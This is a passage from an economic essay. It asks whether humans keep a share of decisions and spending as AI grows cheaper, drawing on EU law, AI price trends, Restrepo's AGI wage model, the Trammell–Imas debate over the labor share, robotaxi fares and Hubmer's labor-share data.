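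Susskind argues that the strength of a reason for keeping decisions human depends on whether it rests partly on results. If it does, some level of AI performance must eventually outweigh it. His example is the argument that human decisions are easier to explain. Doctors pressed to justify a diagnosis often fall back on instinct or experience, so an AI may eventually explain itself better, and the argument would then favor using the AI. A moral theory based only on how a decision is made avoids this problem, but Susskind expects people who hold one to find it harder to ignore results as the results get better. He also thinks it unlikely that people have lexicographic preferences for human doctors or judges, meaning preferences that no improvement in results could outweigh.

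He is probably right about most people. Anyone who would accept an AI judge to avoid 500 wrongful convictions per 1,000 trials places only a finite value on having a human one. But a defender of human judges doesn't need to value them infinitely. In the example, even a perfect AI could prevent only 20 wrongful convictions per 1,000 trials. If having a human judge matters more to her than preventing those 20 convictions and saving the money and time, she has no reason ever to switch. A finite value can therefore be enough to keep human judges permanently, just as a fixed premium above $300 was enough to keep the doctor in the earlier diagnosis example.

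It's also less clear what "worse" means for a judge. A wrongful conviction is an error by anyone's standard, but people disagree about the right sentence for a burglary, and part of a court's purpose is to settle the matter in a way that both sides accept as legitimate. Similarly, an algorithm might pick a more competent president than voters do, but few people would call that an improvement in democracy. Legitimacy is perhaps the best argument for a rule that keeps decisions human regardless of performance, though it applies much better to judges, juries and legislators than to radiologists.

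### What the law requires now

European law gives people some rights to a human decision but falls well short of banning machine decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if another law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. Where a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

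The article covers only fully automated decisions, so a firm might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule by letting firms use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

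Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. For most uses, it doesn't require a human to make the decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's preamble, which is not binding by itself, says that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision.

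Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. A 2026 amendment delayed the deadline for high-risk uses in eight listed areas by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and moved the deadline for other high-risk systems to August 2028. The amendment left the human oversight duties for the eight areas unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

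Still, the delay shows how a legal rule can weaken. Supporters of the delay spoke of reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness, which are both concerns about cost. Even if a rule requires hospitals to ignore cost, legislators still consider cost when they vote on it. As AI's advantage grows, keeping the rule becomes more expensive, and competition from places without such a rule adds to the pressure to weaken it.

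### What a protected domain keeps

Suppose, though, that the rule holds perfectly. Humans make 12% of all decisions, the law reserves those decisions for them permanently, and their number stays the same. (Friis and Riley's 12% refers to occupations, so this is only an illustration.) All other decisions belong to AI and grow by 20% a year. After t years, the human decision share is

12 / (12 + 88 × 1.2^t)

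which is about 0.35% after 20 years. Nobody has broken the rule or changed their mind. Machines simply make 38 times as many decisions as before.

The human share of spending depends on pay. Suppose protected decisions also start with 12% of spending, total income grows by 5% a year, and people spend all of it.

| | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of decisions | 12% | 2.2% | 0.35% |
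| Human share of spending if human pay grows 5% a year | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| If human pay grows 2% a year | 12% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| If human pay doesn't grow | 12% | 7.4% | 4.5% |

The spending share holds only if human pay keeps up with income. A rule that reserves work for humans does not guarantee this, because it stops AI but not other people from competing for the work. If millions of displaced office workers retrained as childcare workers, pay in childcare could fall even with AI banned from the job. Restricting entry through licensing would keep pay up but would hurt the people kept out.

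Legislators could instead try to protect the human share of decisions by requiring humans to make 12% of them, however many there are. After 20 years, the same number of people would have to make 38 times as many decisions. A judge who used to spend an hour on each case would have about 94 seconds. She would have little choice but to sign off on what the AI recommended, so the rule would do little to keep the decisions human.

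A rule for a profession may also fail to cover the need the profession serves. Therapists rank high on Friis and Riley's list, but a law reserving therapy for licensed humans wouldn't stop people from confiding in a chatbot. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that users already form emotional bonds with systems such as Replika and Character.ai. They expect the value of human presence to last in professional care but to be more vulnerable in companionship.

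Reserving even a small share of decisions for humans can matter a great deal for control. If the 0.35% includes passing laws, declaring war and shutting down AI systems, humans may keep more power than they would by making half of all decisions about spelling and delivery routes. Moon and Boudreaux's proposal for a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions has this advantage over a rule that protects jobs. But the advantage is much smaller if AI systems control the agenda, for example by writing the bills that legislators vote on.

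## Whether AI's cost advantage keeps growing in the prices people face

Most buyers have no moral objection to AI and no legal duty to use humans. Whether they eventually switch depends on whether R, the ratio of human to AI cost, grows without limit. AI is getting cheaper, but R also depends on what human workers charge. If that falls as fast as AI's price, R stops growing.

### How fast AI gets cheaper

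Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks up to early 2025, and found declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens (the word fragments that sellers charge by). By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions fell 40-fold a year. It is less sure about the fastest declines, which were also the most recent.

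Prices per token understate the cost of using newer models, which often write much more text while working through a problem. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score in science, mathematics and programming fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for the rest.

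*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds slower declines over a longer period. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or just under threefold a year, and the prices of mid-range models halve only every 1.55 years.

If human fees stay the same, R grows quickly even at the slower rates. A buyer who will pay up to 1,000 times the AI's price for a human decision-maker would keep choosing the human for ten years if R doubled annually. She would do so for three or four years if AI became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, and for 13 years if it became 1.7 times cheaper each year.

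For someone who always wants the best AI, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. This doesn't reduce R, which compares decisions of equal quality. A patient who insists on the newest system benefits from AI's progress through better decisions rather than lower prices, and may pay more than for last year's system.

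### Chips that hold their value

The computing cost of an AI decision is roughly a chip's hourly rent times the hours of chip time the decision takes. The chip time per decision has been falling fast, but the hourly rent has recently risen.

The hourly price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most people in the industry had expected the rent on the H100, which launched in 2022, to fall once the much more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, some customers were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Chinese sources in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) describe a smaller rise. The exact price level is uncertain, since EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions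 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 for October 2025.

Philip Trammell gave Patel a pessimistic description of Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper computing. He said the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it as fast as manufacturers supply more. Patel suggested that AI may have ended this. A smarter model can do more valuable work on the same chip, so anyone who uses the chip for something else gives up more value. If an hour of chip time could earn $50 writing software, nobody would use it to answer questions about a rash for $2.

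But R would stop growing only if rents rose as fast as chips became more productive. If the rise that SemiAnalysis reports continued for a year, rents would slightly more than double. If better algorithms cut the chip time per decision to a third over the same year, each decision would still become about 28% cheaper, and R would grow by 38% instead of tripling.

Five months of rising rents may also reflect a temporary shortage. Supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Scarce chips have so far slowed R's growth but have not stopped it.

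### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Scarce computing matters more in the long run because it limits how far human pay can fall. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He assumes that the computing needed for each kind of work eventually settles at a finite amount, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit.

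Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. To keep growing, the economy needs more and more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include energy, logistics, science and decision-making. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within bounds. He suggests that hospitality, the arts and the work of judges might be supplementary.

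AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. If some of it were left to people alone, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until it was worth using computing to do it. People may go on doing such work alongside AI. They may also keep some supplementary work to themselves, if the computing needed to replace them is more valuable elsewhere.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

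output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's stock of computing, H is the computing it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker now adds to output only by saving computing, so her wage is A times the computing needed to reproduce her work. People who do supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than the computing needed to reproduce their work would produce, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate it.

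Suppose reproducing an hour of a worker's labor takes 10 units of computing and each unit produces $2 of output. She earns $20 an hour. The table shows an economy with 1,000 workers like her.

| | Start | Computing grows 10-fold | Computing grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of computing (Q) | 90,000 | 900,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Output per hour | $200,000 | $1.82 million | $18.02 million |
| Hourly wage | $20 | $20 | $20 |
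| Labor share | 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

The labor share, H/(Q + H), goes to zero although nobody has lost her job or taken a pay cut.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers together about 10^21. If reproducing a person's work takes as much computing as that person's brain does, computing would have to grow by a factor of 8 million to 800 million before the labor share of eight billion people fell to 1%. If computing grows 2.6-fold a year, that would take about 17 to 21 years. This estimate is very rough, since AI may need far more or far less computing than a brain for the same work.

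The share of tasks that people do may shrink more slowly than exponentially. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that improves as it collects data. Where automation eventually becomes complete, the human share falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, a share of 10% after ten years would still be 1% after a hundred. Long-run wages stagnate in this model too, while output explodes.

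Much depends on Restrepo's argument that enough computing can make up for any lack of a "human touch". He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked one. On this view, a preference for humans only increases the computing needed to replace them. That seems reasonable for a diagnosis but much less so for a concert that people attend because a human is performing. If no amount of computing can replace the performer, and people will pay more and more to hear her, the labor share need not go to zero. Trammell's formula, in which the labor share climbs toward 100%, assumes goods of this sort.

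### Employed on a vanishing share

In Restrepo's long run, R is at most 1. Having AI do the hour of work that earns the worker $20 would also cost $20, so R is 1 for that work. It is below 1 for supplementary work that AI leaves to people. R can rise quickly today because people can still earn good money doing things AI can't do, and anyone who hires them has to match that pay. Once AI can do everything, people no longer have that alternative to keep the price of their work up.

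When R is 1, a patient who would pay even 1% extra for a human chooses the human. But premiums like this add little to labor's share of income. If every customer in the table would pay 50% extra, the wage would rise to $30 and the labor share in the last column would rise from 0.11% to about 0.17%.

A small premium won't keep people in every job, though. Suppose the same worker could also do bookkeeping, and AI needs only 2 units of computing for an hour of it. AI bookkeeping then costs $4 an hour, and she won't leave her $20-an-hour job to do it for less. R in bookkeeping is therefore 5, and only a client with a premium of at least 400% would hire her. R has stopped growing here too, but it is high enough to keep people out of the decisions AI makes most efficiently.

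Keeping some jobs exclusively human would raise R in the others. Nottingham, in an essay on how humans lose their share of wages, discusses a model in which society reserves jobs such as priest and judge for people. If there are enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. This is good for workers, but it makes a human bookkeeper very expensive to hire if the bookkeeper could earn a judge's salary instead. Nottingham also relays the point that high wages give companies a reason to automate the work that still earns them.

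AI's cost advantage doesn't by itself determine whether people could live on their pay. If AI needed only a tenth of the computing for every task, each unit of computing would also produce ten times as much, and real wages would stay the same. A worker loses when AI's efficiency improves more at her job than at others. Restrepo shows that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

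That guarantee fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land and energy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects this to happen eventually. A large enough population of AI workers could bid up the price of land until a person's wages no longer bought enough food. Before AI, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labor became scarce. AI workers need only energy, which may cost much less than keeping a human alive. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Restrepo's reply to the general worry is that wages and land rents together would still rise, which helps landowners. Barnett stresses that people could live well on dividends or benefits even if their wages collapsed.

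### What a pay cut can't fix

Suppose an AI consultation costs $1 and patients will pay 50% extra for a doctor. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day can then earn at most $30 a day. If she won't work for less than $100 a day, she has to charge $5, and only patients willing to pay a premium of at least 400% will come. Each time the AI's price halves, the ratio of her minimum fee to that price doubles. A minimum acceptable level of pay therefore makes R grow again, and a fixed percentage premium eventually becomes too small to cover the difference.

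The floor may be a legal minimum wage, the cost of living, or the wage below which she would rather stay at home. AI could also raise it. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who find their jobs less meaningful once a machine could do them. Employers may then have to pay them more, which makes automation more likely. Other people have no floor. A free AI can't undercut someone who enjoys sitting on a charity's board without pay, though her work adds nothing to the labor share.

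Mistakes are harder to make up for with low pay. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb analyze production in which the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole product. Suppose a product takes ten steps and AI gets each one right 99% of the time. The product then comes out right 90.4% of the time, but only 82.2% of the time if a person who is right 90% of the time takes over one step. If a working product is worth $1,000, the firm loses an average of $82 per product. If the AI's step cost $1, the firm saves only that much by using the person, who would have to pay it $81 per product for it to break even.

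Customers could cover the loss by paying 10% more for a product with one human step, not counting the human's wages. Ten human steps would require them to pay 159% more. Premiums might therefore keep a person in one visible role, such as the doctor who delivers the diagnosis, long after AI has taken over the rest of the work.

Speed is a similar problem. Patel expects firms to organize production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read, so involving a human would slow the whole process.

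A person who does a step more cheaply than AI may still cost the firm more once it counts the handovers. If she does a step for $1 that costs AI $2, but passing the work to her and back costs another $2, her step would cost the firm $3 in total, so it uses AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that firms may give AI a step at which humans have the comparative advantage to avoid these handover costs. Consistent with this, its data show that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it. Handover costs make economists' usual reassurance, that there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring, rather weak for jobs inside automated organizations. The reassurance is stronger for a therapist or a music teacher, whose customer deals with only one person.

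A human adviser can lower his fee to compete with AI, but someone who decides for herself has no fee to lower. If she spends two hours a month managing her savings, she gives up that time, which becomes more valuable as she finds more to do with it, and any returns she loses by choosing worse than an AI would. Falling wages therefore don't limit AI's cost advantage over people who decide for themselves, even though the laboratory evidence of a premium is strongest for them.

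### When the advantage levels off

R may also stop growing because computing is only part of what an AI decision costs. Suppose a visit to find out whether a sore throat needs antibiotics costs $40 for the swab, premises and insurance, whoever decides. A doctor's judgment adds $20 and an AI's adds $10, so R is 60/50, or 1.2. If the AI's judgment becomes free, R rises to 60/40, or 1.5, and can't go any higher. A patient willing to pay a premium of 50% or more for a doctor would then never switch to the AI.

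Better decisions don't do much to change this, because there is little left to improve. In the formula Gundlach and colleagues use for test scores, multiplying spending by a given factor always multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same constant. If one such increase raises a score from 50% to 90%, the next raises it to 98.8% and the one after that to 99.9%. If the doctor already makes the right choice 95% of the time, and a wrong one does $100 of harm, a perfect AI is worth only $5 more per visit.

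How many patients would stay with the doctor depends on which evidence describes them. Laboratory experiments found average premiums of 5% to 15%, far below the 50% needed to stay when R reaches 1.5. But a patient could gain at most $25 by switching, counting both the saving and the better decision, and respondents in the Hong Kong survey valued having a human at more than twice that. If those amounts are fixed, most respondents would never switch. If premiums instead follow the Pareto pattern with an α of 1, two thirds of patients would stay when R reaches 1.5.

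The ceiling of 1.5 holds only while AI and the doctor both have the same $40 of other costs. If a $10 home test let the AI do without the premises and most of the insurance, while patients still had to visit the doctor, R could reach 6. It is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed, that R will level off for routine medical decisions, especially those that require a physical examination.

It is implausible that AI's advantage stays small when decisions are made against rivals. Suppose several trading firms look for mispriced shares, and whoever spots one first takes the whole profit. A human trader who is right as often as the AI but a second slower earns nothing. To keep him, the firm's owner would have to accept a premium equal to everything the AI would have earned. The advantage does not shrink when every firm's AI is nearly perfect, because the profit still goes to whoever is first.

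Trammell expects something similar in politics. He told Patel that the habit of trusting only humans to legislate, judge or sit on juries is probably temporary, since political systems run by AI will tend to outcompete the others once they are much more efficient. The argument is most convincing for military command, where a slower decision can lose a war. It is weaker for small-claims courts, because a country can survive for a very long time with slower courts than its neighbor's.

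## Whether new machine-made goods outgrow the demand for human work

Trammell's formula, in which nearly all spending ends up going to human work, assumes that machines make more and more of the same goods until people tire of them. Trammell himself doubts this assumption and expects machines to keep inventing things that people would rather have than another concert. Imas accepts that new machine-made goods will appear, but thinks richer people will still move much of their spending to human work.

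They disagree about the spending share and the labor share. The decision share would probably fall either way, because many of the new goods would consist of machine decisions. An AI that monitored a patient's blood all day might make thousands of small choices that nobody would have paid a doctor to make.

### A ceiling that invention raises

Let N be the most utility that machine goods can provide, however many of them a person has. With K machine units and L human units per person, Trammell writes utility as

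u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If N is 10, this formula is the earlier one with machine goods counted in units a tenth as large. An invention such as the car raises N. The table shows the human share of spending when L is 1 and N starts at 10.

| Machine units per person (K) | N stays at 10 | N grows with the square root of K | N grows in proportion to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
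| 50 | 52% | 6% | 2% |
| 80 | 93% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

Invention that lags far behind production, as in the third column, only delays the shift to human work. To hold the human share at 20% while machine goods grew from 30 units to 3,000, inventors would have to raise the ceiling 39-fold.

That condition is hard to meet, but it assumes inventions are free. Trammell also considers an economy in which some machines do research and their income also goes to capital, which makes the condition much easier to meet. The human share eventually goes to zero if every doubling of research raises the ceiling by the same percentage, however small, but levels off if each doubling adds only a fixed amount. Human work comes to dominate only if research runs into a limit, or something close to one.

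Good ideas may get harder to find, but Trammell doesn't think this would help workers. More of the old goods can't make up for a lack of new ones, so people would put a growing share of their machines into research. He notes that research and development has taken a growing share of the economy, while live music has not.

He expects the ceiling to keep rising because of historical precedent. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have observed that people were likely to get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, that nobody wanted an endless supply of them, and that a song took as much labor as ever. The economist could reasonably have predicted that people would one day spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, they spend almost none of it on singers, because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

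The example shows how new goods can hold down spending on a human service. It doesn't show that new goods reduce wages, because people designed and built the cars and phones. New goods would reduce the labor share only if machines could both invent and produce them.

The ceiling also may not be able to rise forever. A person has one brain and 24 hours a day, and there may be a limit to how enjoyable an hour can be. Trammell thinks the range of possible inventions is so large that people won't reach a hard limit for an extremely long time. He adds that some inventions might raise the limit itself, for example by changing the brain to experience more well-being.

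### Why Coca-Cola lost its share

Trammell makes the same argument about a single product. Suppose 7Up and Coke were the only sodas, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed the same. 7Up would become nearly worthless, and almost all the money people spent on soda would go to Coke.

Americans now have many times as much soda per person as they did a century ago. The Coca-Cola Company can restrict the supply of Coke to whatever quantity earns it the most, a power workers would have only if they all belonged to one union that set the total supply of labor. Despite this control over supply, the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Competitors, who had no reason to flood the market with 7Up, developed new drinks instead. The more people were willing to pay for Coke, the more a competitor could earn by inventing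 an alternative.

For a fixed supply of Coke to keep a constant share of a growing economy forever, its price would have to rise without limit. Eventually, even with astronomical amounts of matter and energy, nobody could make a drink that anyone preferred to an ounce of Coke. Trammell finds this hard to believe of Coke and only slightly easier to believe of people. Labor has kept its share so far because no machine could match human minds and hands. Once machines can, only being human will set people apart, and that sort of distinction has not been enough for brands with loyal customers to keep their share.

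He allows for exceptions. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch much stronger computers, and perhaps no amount of research would produce entertainment they liked better than watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

One weakness of the comparison is that Coke is a single recipe, while human work includes many services, and people keep inventing new ones. A fairer comparison might be between Coke and one occupation, such as court jester. Jesters have nearly vanished, but other entertainers have replaced them. So the result depends on whether machines invent new machine-made goods faster than people, perhaps with machines' help, invent new things to do for one another.

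### Machine goods without a limit

Some uses of machines may never lose their appeal, even without new inventions. Trammell suggests extra years of life and, for some people, philanthropy. His example is a utilitarian who wants to increase total happiness and believes machines can run happy artificial minds, so she values the thousandth such mind as much as the first.

Suppose she values each machine unit she gives to artificial minds at 0.1 units of her own utility. In the original formula, she stops buying machine goods for herself after 4.6 units, because another would add less than 0.1 to her utility, and spends the rest on artificial minds. If everyone were like her and had 100 machine units and one human unit, human work would get 3.5% of spending, compared with nearly all of it without the philanthropy.

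Few people want to fill the world with artificial minds, but many want to live longer. The effect of longer lives on demand for human work is unclear, because someone who bought an extra century of life from machines would also have another century in which to attend concerts by human performers.

### The time that human service takes

Machine-made goods make human service less attractive by competing for people's time as well as their money. Trammell takes this point from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1965 that the time it takes to consume something often matters more than its price. Most people, for example, wouldn't sit through a dull film even if the ticket were free.

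Let L now be the fraction of her time that someone spends with a human provider, and let N stand for the quality of machine goods. Her utility is

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Her utility is N(1 − e^(−K)) if she spends all her time on machine goods and 1 if she spends all of it with a human. Moving a little time from machines to the human therefore changes her utility in proportion to 1 − N(1 − e^(−K)). Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, she is better off with no human service, even if it is free. This happens when K reaches 0.69 if N is 2, but never happens if N is below 1.

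No fixed premium could keep the human competitive in this case. A premium larger than the doctor's fee was enough to do so against a free AI, but here the human has become worse than the alternative even at a price of zero, so cutting the fee doesn't help.

The formula is too harsh because it values every hour with a human equally, when the first hour of company in a day is surely worth more than the tenth. If the last term is √L instead of L, someone who gets A from spending all her time on machine goods spends a fraction 1/(4A²) of her time with humans. With 16 waking hours, that is four hours when A is 1, one hour when A is 2 and about ten minutes when A is 5. Her time with humans shrinks as A grows but never reaches zero, and she might spend those ten minutes with a friend instead of someone she pays.

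Trammell lists other things that people have in limited supply. Every meal a human cooks uses up appetite, every guided hike uses up stamina, and every handmade table takes up space in the house. He concedes that machines can also make human services more enjoyable, as modern sound equipment does for concerts, but he expects the machine alternatives to improve at least as much.

The argument applies better to companionship and entertainment than to decisions. A fund manager's clients spend almost none of their own time when they leave decisions to a human. A patient spends an afternoon seeing a doctor, and a defendant may wait a year for a judge. For people who insist on a human decision, the main drawback is delay, which is a bigger drawback if an AI would have decided at once.

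### What riders pay to go without a driver

Trammell gives driverless taxis as an example of a machine service that people prefer outright. He thinks rich people who prefer Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free, just as hardly anyone would go back to horses.

Ride fares show a milder version of this. In its first study of Waymo, published in 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo cost on average 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. Among people who had used Waymo, 70% preferred it to Uber and Lyft. Molla reported in *As the race for autonomy heats up* that at peak hours a Waymo cost about $9.50 more than an Uber and $11 more than a Lyft.

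Obi then compared nearly 95,000 rides in the San Francisco area between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026.

| | Average fare | Change since April 2025 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | −3.6% | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | +12% | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | +7% | 5.1 minutes |

The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that a rider who took a Waymo at the average fare paid $2.22 more than for an Uber and waited longer. She turned down the Uber even though it cost 11% less, so her premium for a human driver was below −11%. Judged by fares, R was about 0.89. A buyer with a negative premium can switch to the machine before it becomes cheaper than the human.

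In the first study, only 42.7% of all respondents would pay extra for a driverless ride. Waymo also had only about 1,000 cars at the time of the second, so it could fill them with the customers willing to pay the most. Some of the appeal may wear off, since Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) describes riders as willing to pay more for the novelty. Tesla's low average fare of $8.17 doesn't show what people will pay to have no driver, because its cars in California still carried an employee.

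The gap may have narrowed because Waymo is running out of riders who will pay extra or because, as Obi suggests, it has decided to compete on price. Other companies may still try charging more. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported in August that a ride with Zoox, another driverless service, could cost more than an Uber.

It is hard to separate what riders pay for a better ride from what they pay for the absence of a human driver. Interviews in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) suggest that the two overlap. Riders of Apollo Go, a Chinese service, liked that the car never took a deliberate detour and never asked for an extra five or ten yuan to cover the empty trip back. Both are things human drivers may do out of self-interest. People value a friend or therapist partly for having a mind of their own, but mostly find this a nuisance in a hired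 driver.

Driving is therefore a poor guide to medicine or teaching, but it shows that an occupation can employ many people and involve constant human contact even if customers don't much value having a human do the work. Before robotaxis existed, a researcher who saw rich people taking more taxis could easily have concluded that they valued having a human driver.

### A race between income and technology

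Two of the forces in this dispute also appear in American data from before modern AI. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, asked why labor's share of US income held steady for decades after the Second World War and then fell. The numbers below come from a December 2018 draft of the paper.

Hubmer calculated what fraction of each product's price ends up as wages, using government tables that trace products through their supply chains. The tables cover more than 360 goods and services every five years from 1982 to 2007. He combined them with the spending records of 91,894 households to find what fraction of each household's spending goes to labor. This fraction was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. If people who get richer start to spend as the rich do, economic growth should raise the labor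 share.

To measure the opposing force, Hubmer looked at which products had lost the most labor. Their producers relied heavily on equipment and software, which became about 6.3% cheaper each year relative to consumer goods. From this he estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 1.35. Because that is above 1, cheaper machines reduce the share of costs that firms pay in wages. His model then splits the change in the labor share, in percentage points, as follows.

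| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Richer households buy more labor-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Firms replace labor with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Buyers switch to goods that cheaper machines make cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total in the model (rounded) | +0.4 | −5.5 |
| Total in the data | +0.2 | −6.8 |

The income effect added about 0.13 points a year in the first period and 0.14 in the second, so richer households' taste for labor-intensive goods did not weaken. The effect of replacing labor with capital grew from 0.11 points a year to 0.32. Labor did worse in the second period because technological change sped up, and AI could speed it up much more.

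Trammell takes this as support for his view. He argues that each good in Hubmer's data is a large and changing collection of products, and that new products have on average used more capital than the ones they replaced. His interpretation is plausible, but the model contains a fixed list of goods, and the figures would be the same if firms had made the same goods with more machines.

Imas interprets Hubmer's work as showing that rising incomes can shift spending toward labor-intensive work while technology lowers the overall labor share. Imas also told Patel that accounting changes have made it controversial whether the US labor share has fallen.

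Neither reading shows that richer people want human workers. A good counts as labor-intensive if much of its price goes to wages anywhere in its supply chain, even if the buyer never meets a worker. A hotel guest pays for laundry staff and accountants as well as the receptionist, and might not notice if machines replaced the first two.

### Musicians and waiters

Better evidence of a taste for humans would be jobs that survived after a machine could do them. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, collects such cases in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, although the player piano, invented in 1895, could perform without one. Recordings of the best bands in history are nearly free, but bars still pay bad bands to play live. More than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, the most in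 records going back to 1850.

However, a reader commenting on the essay pointed out that the number of musicians in Ozimek's chart had risen about 2.5-fold since 1900, while the population had risen more than 4.5-fold. The country had roughly one musician for every 950 people in 1900 and has roughly one for every 1,700 now. Americans have become far richer since 1900, so the number of musicians per person should have risen if live music were a strong luxury and nothing had replaced it.

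The history of music fits Trammell's argument rather well, because new products hurt musicians more than an imitation of them did. The player piano copied what a pianist did, and it is now a curiosity. Recordings and films with sound offered things no pianist could, such as a famous orchestra in the living room, and they ended the job of the cinema musician, as Ozimek acknowledges. The same history also gives Imas some support, since there are still about half as many musicians per person as there were before 130 years of competition from machines.

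Ozimek's other main example is waiters. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak, and the government expects the number to fall by only 1% over a decade. He overstates the case when he says that this job has been fully automated on paper, since tablets can't carry food to the table. His observation that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets is better evidence, because their customers could easily order on a screen and evidently don't want to.

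He describes the human touch as a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer, but admits that empirical evidence is hard to find. Even if he is right, Imas's argument depends on the stronger claim that human service is a luxury, because spending on a normal good can still grow more slowly than income.

### What Trammell and Imas still dispute

Imas expects spending to return to human work, so he calls the decline of artisans one stage in a longer process. He also says that Trammell asks what happens to labor's share of the whole economy in the very long run, while he himself asks which sectors in rich countries will gain spending and jobs as AI makes ordinary goods cheap.

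Trammell replied in the comments under Imas's essay that, if so, the labor share depends on the answer to his own question. He added that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on artisanal goods since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet they still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors gave them other things to buy.

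Imas replied that medieval buyers never had to choose between an artisan and a good automated substitute, while today's rich have that choice and still favor human work. This is a strong answer for clothes and furniture, but not for teaching or nursing, where good automated substitutes have barely existed.

In the June 2026 conversation with Patel, he also objected to using performers as the test, because most of the work he has in mind is in fields such as medicine. Trammell granted in the comments that if such fields count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot and could keep rising.

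Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many of the nearly 50 million Americans in Imas's relational sector have their jobs because customers want a person, and how many because no machine can do the work yet. The 50 million figure is best treated as an upper limit on the first group.

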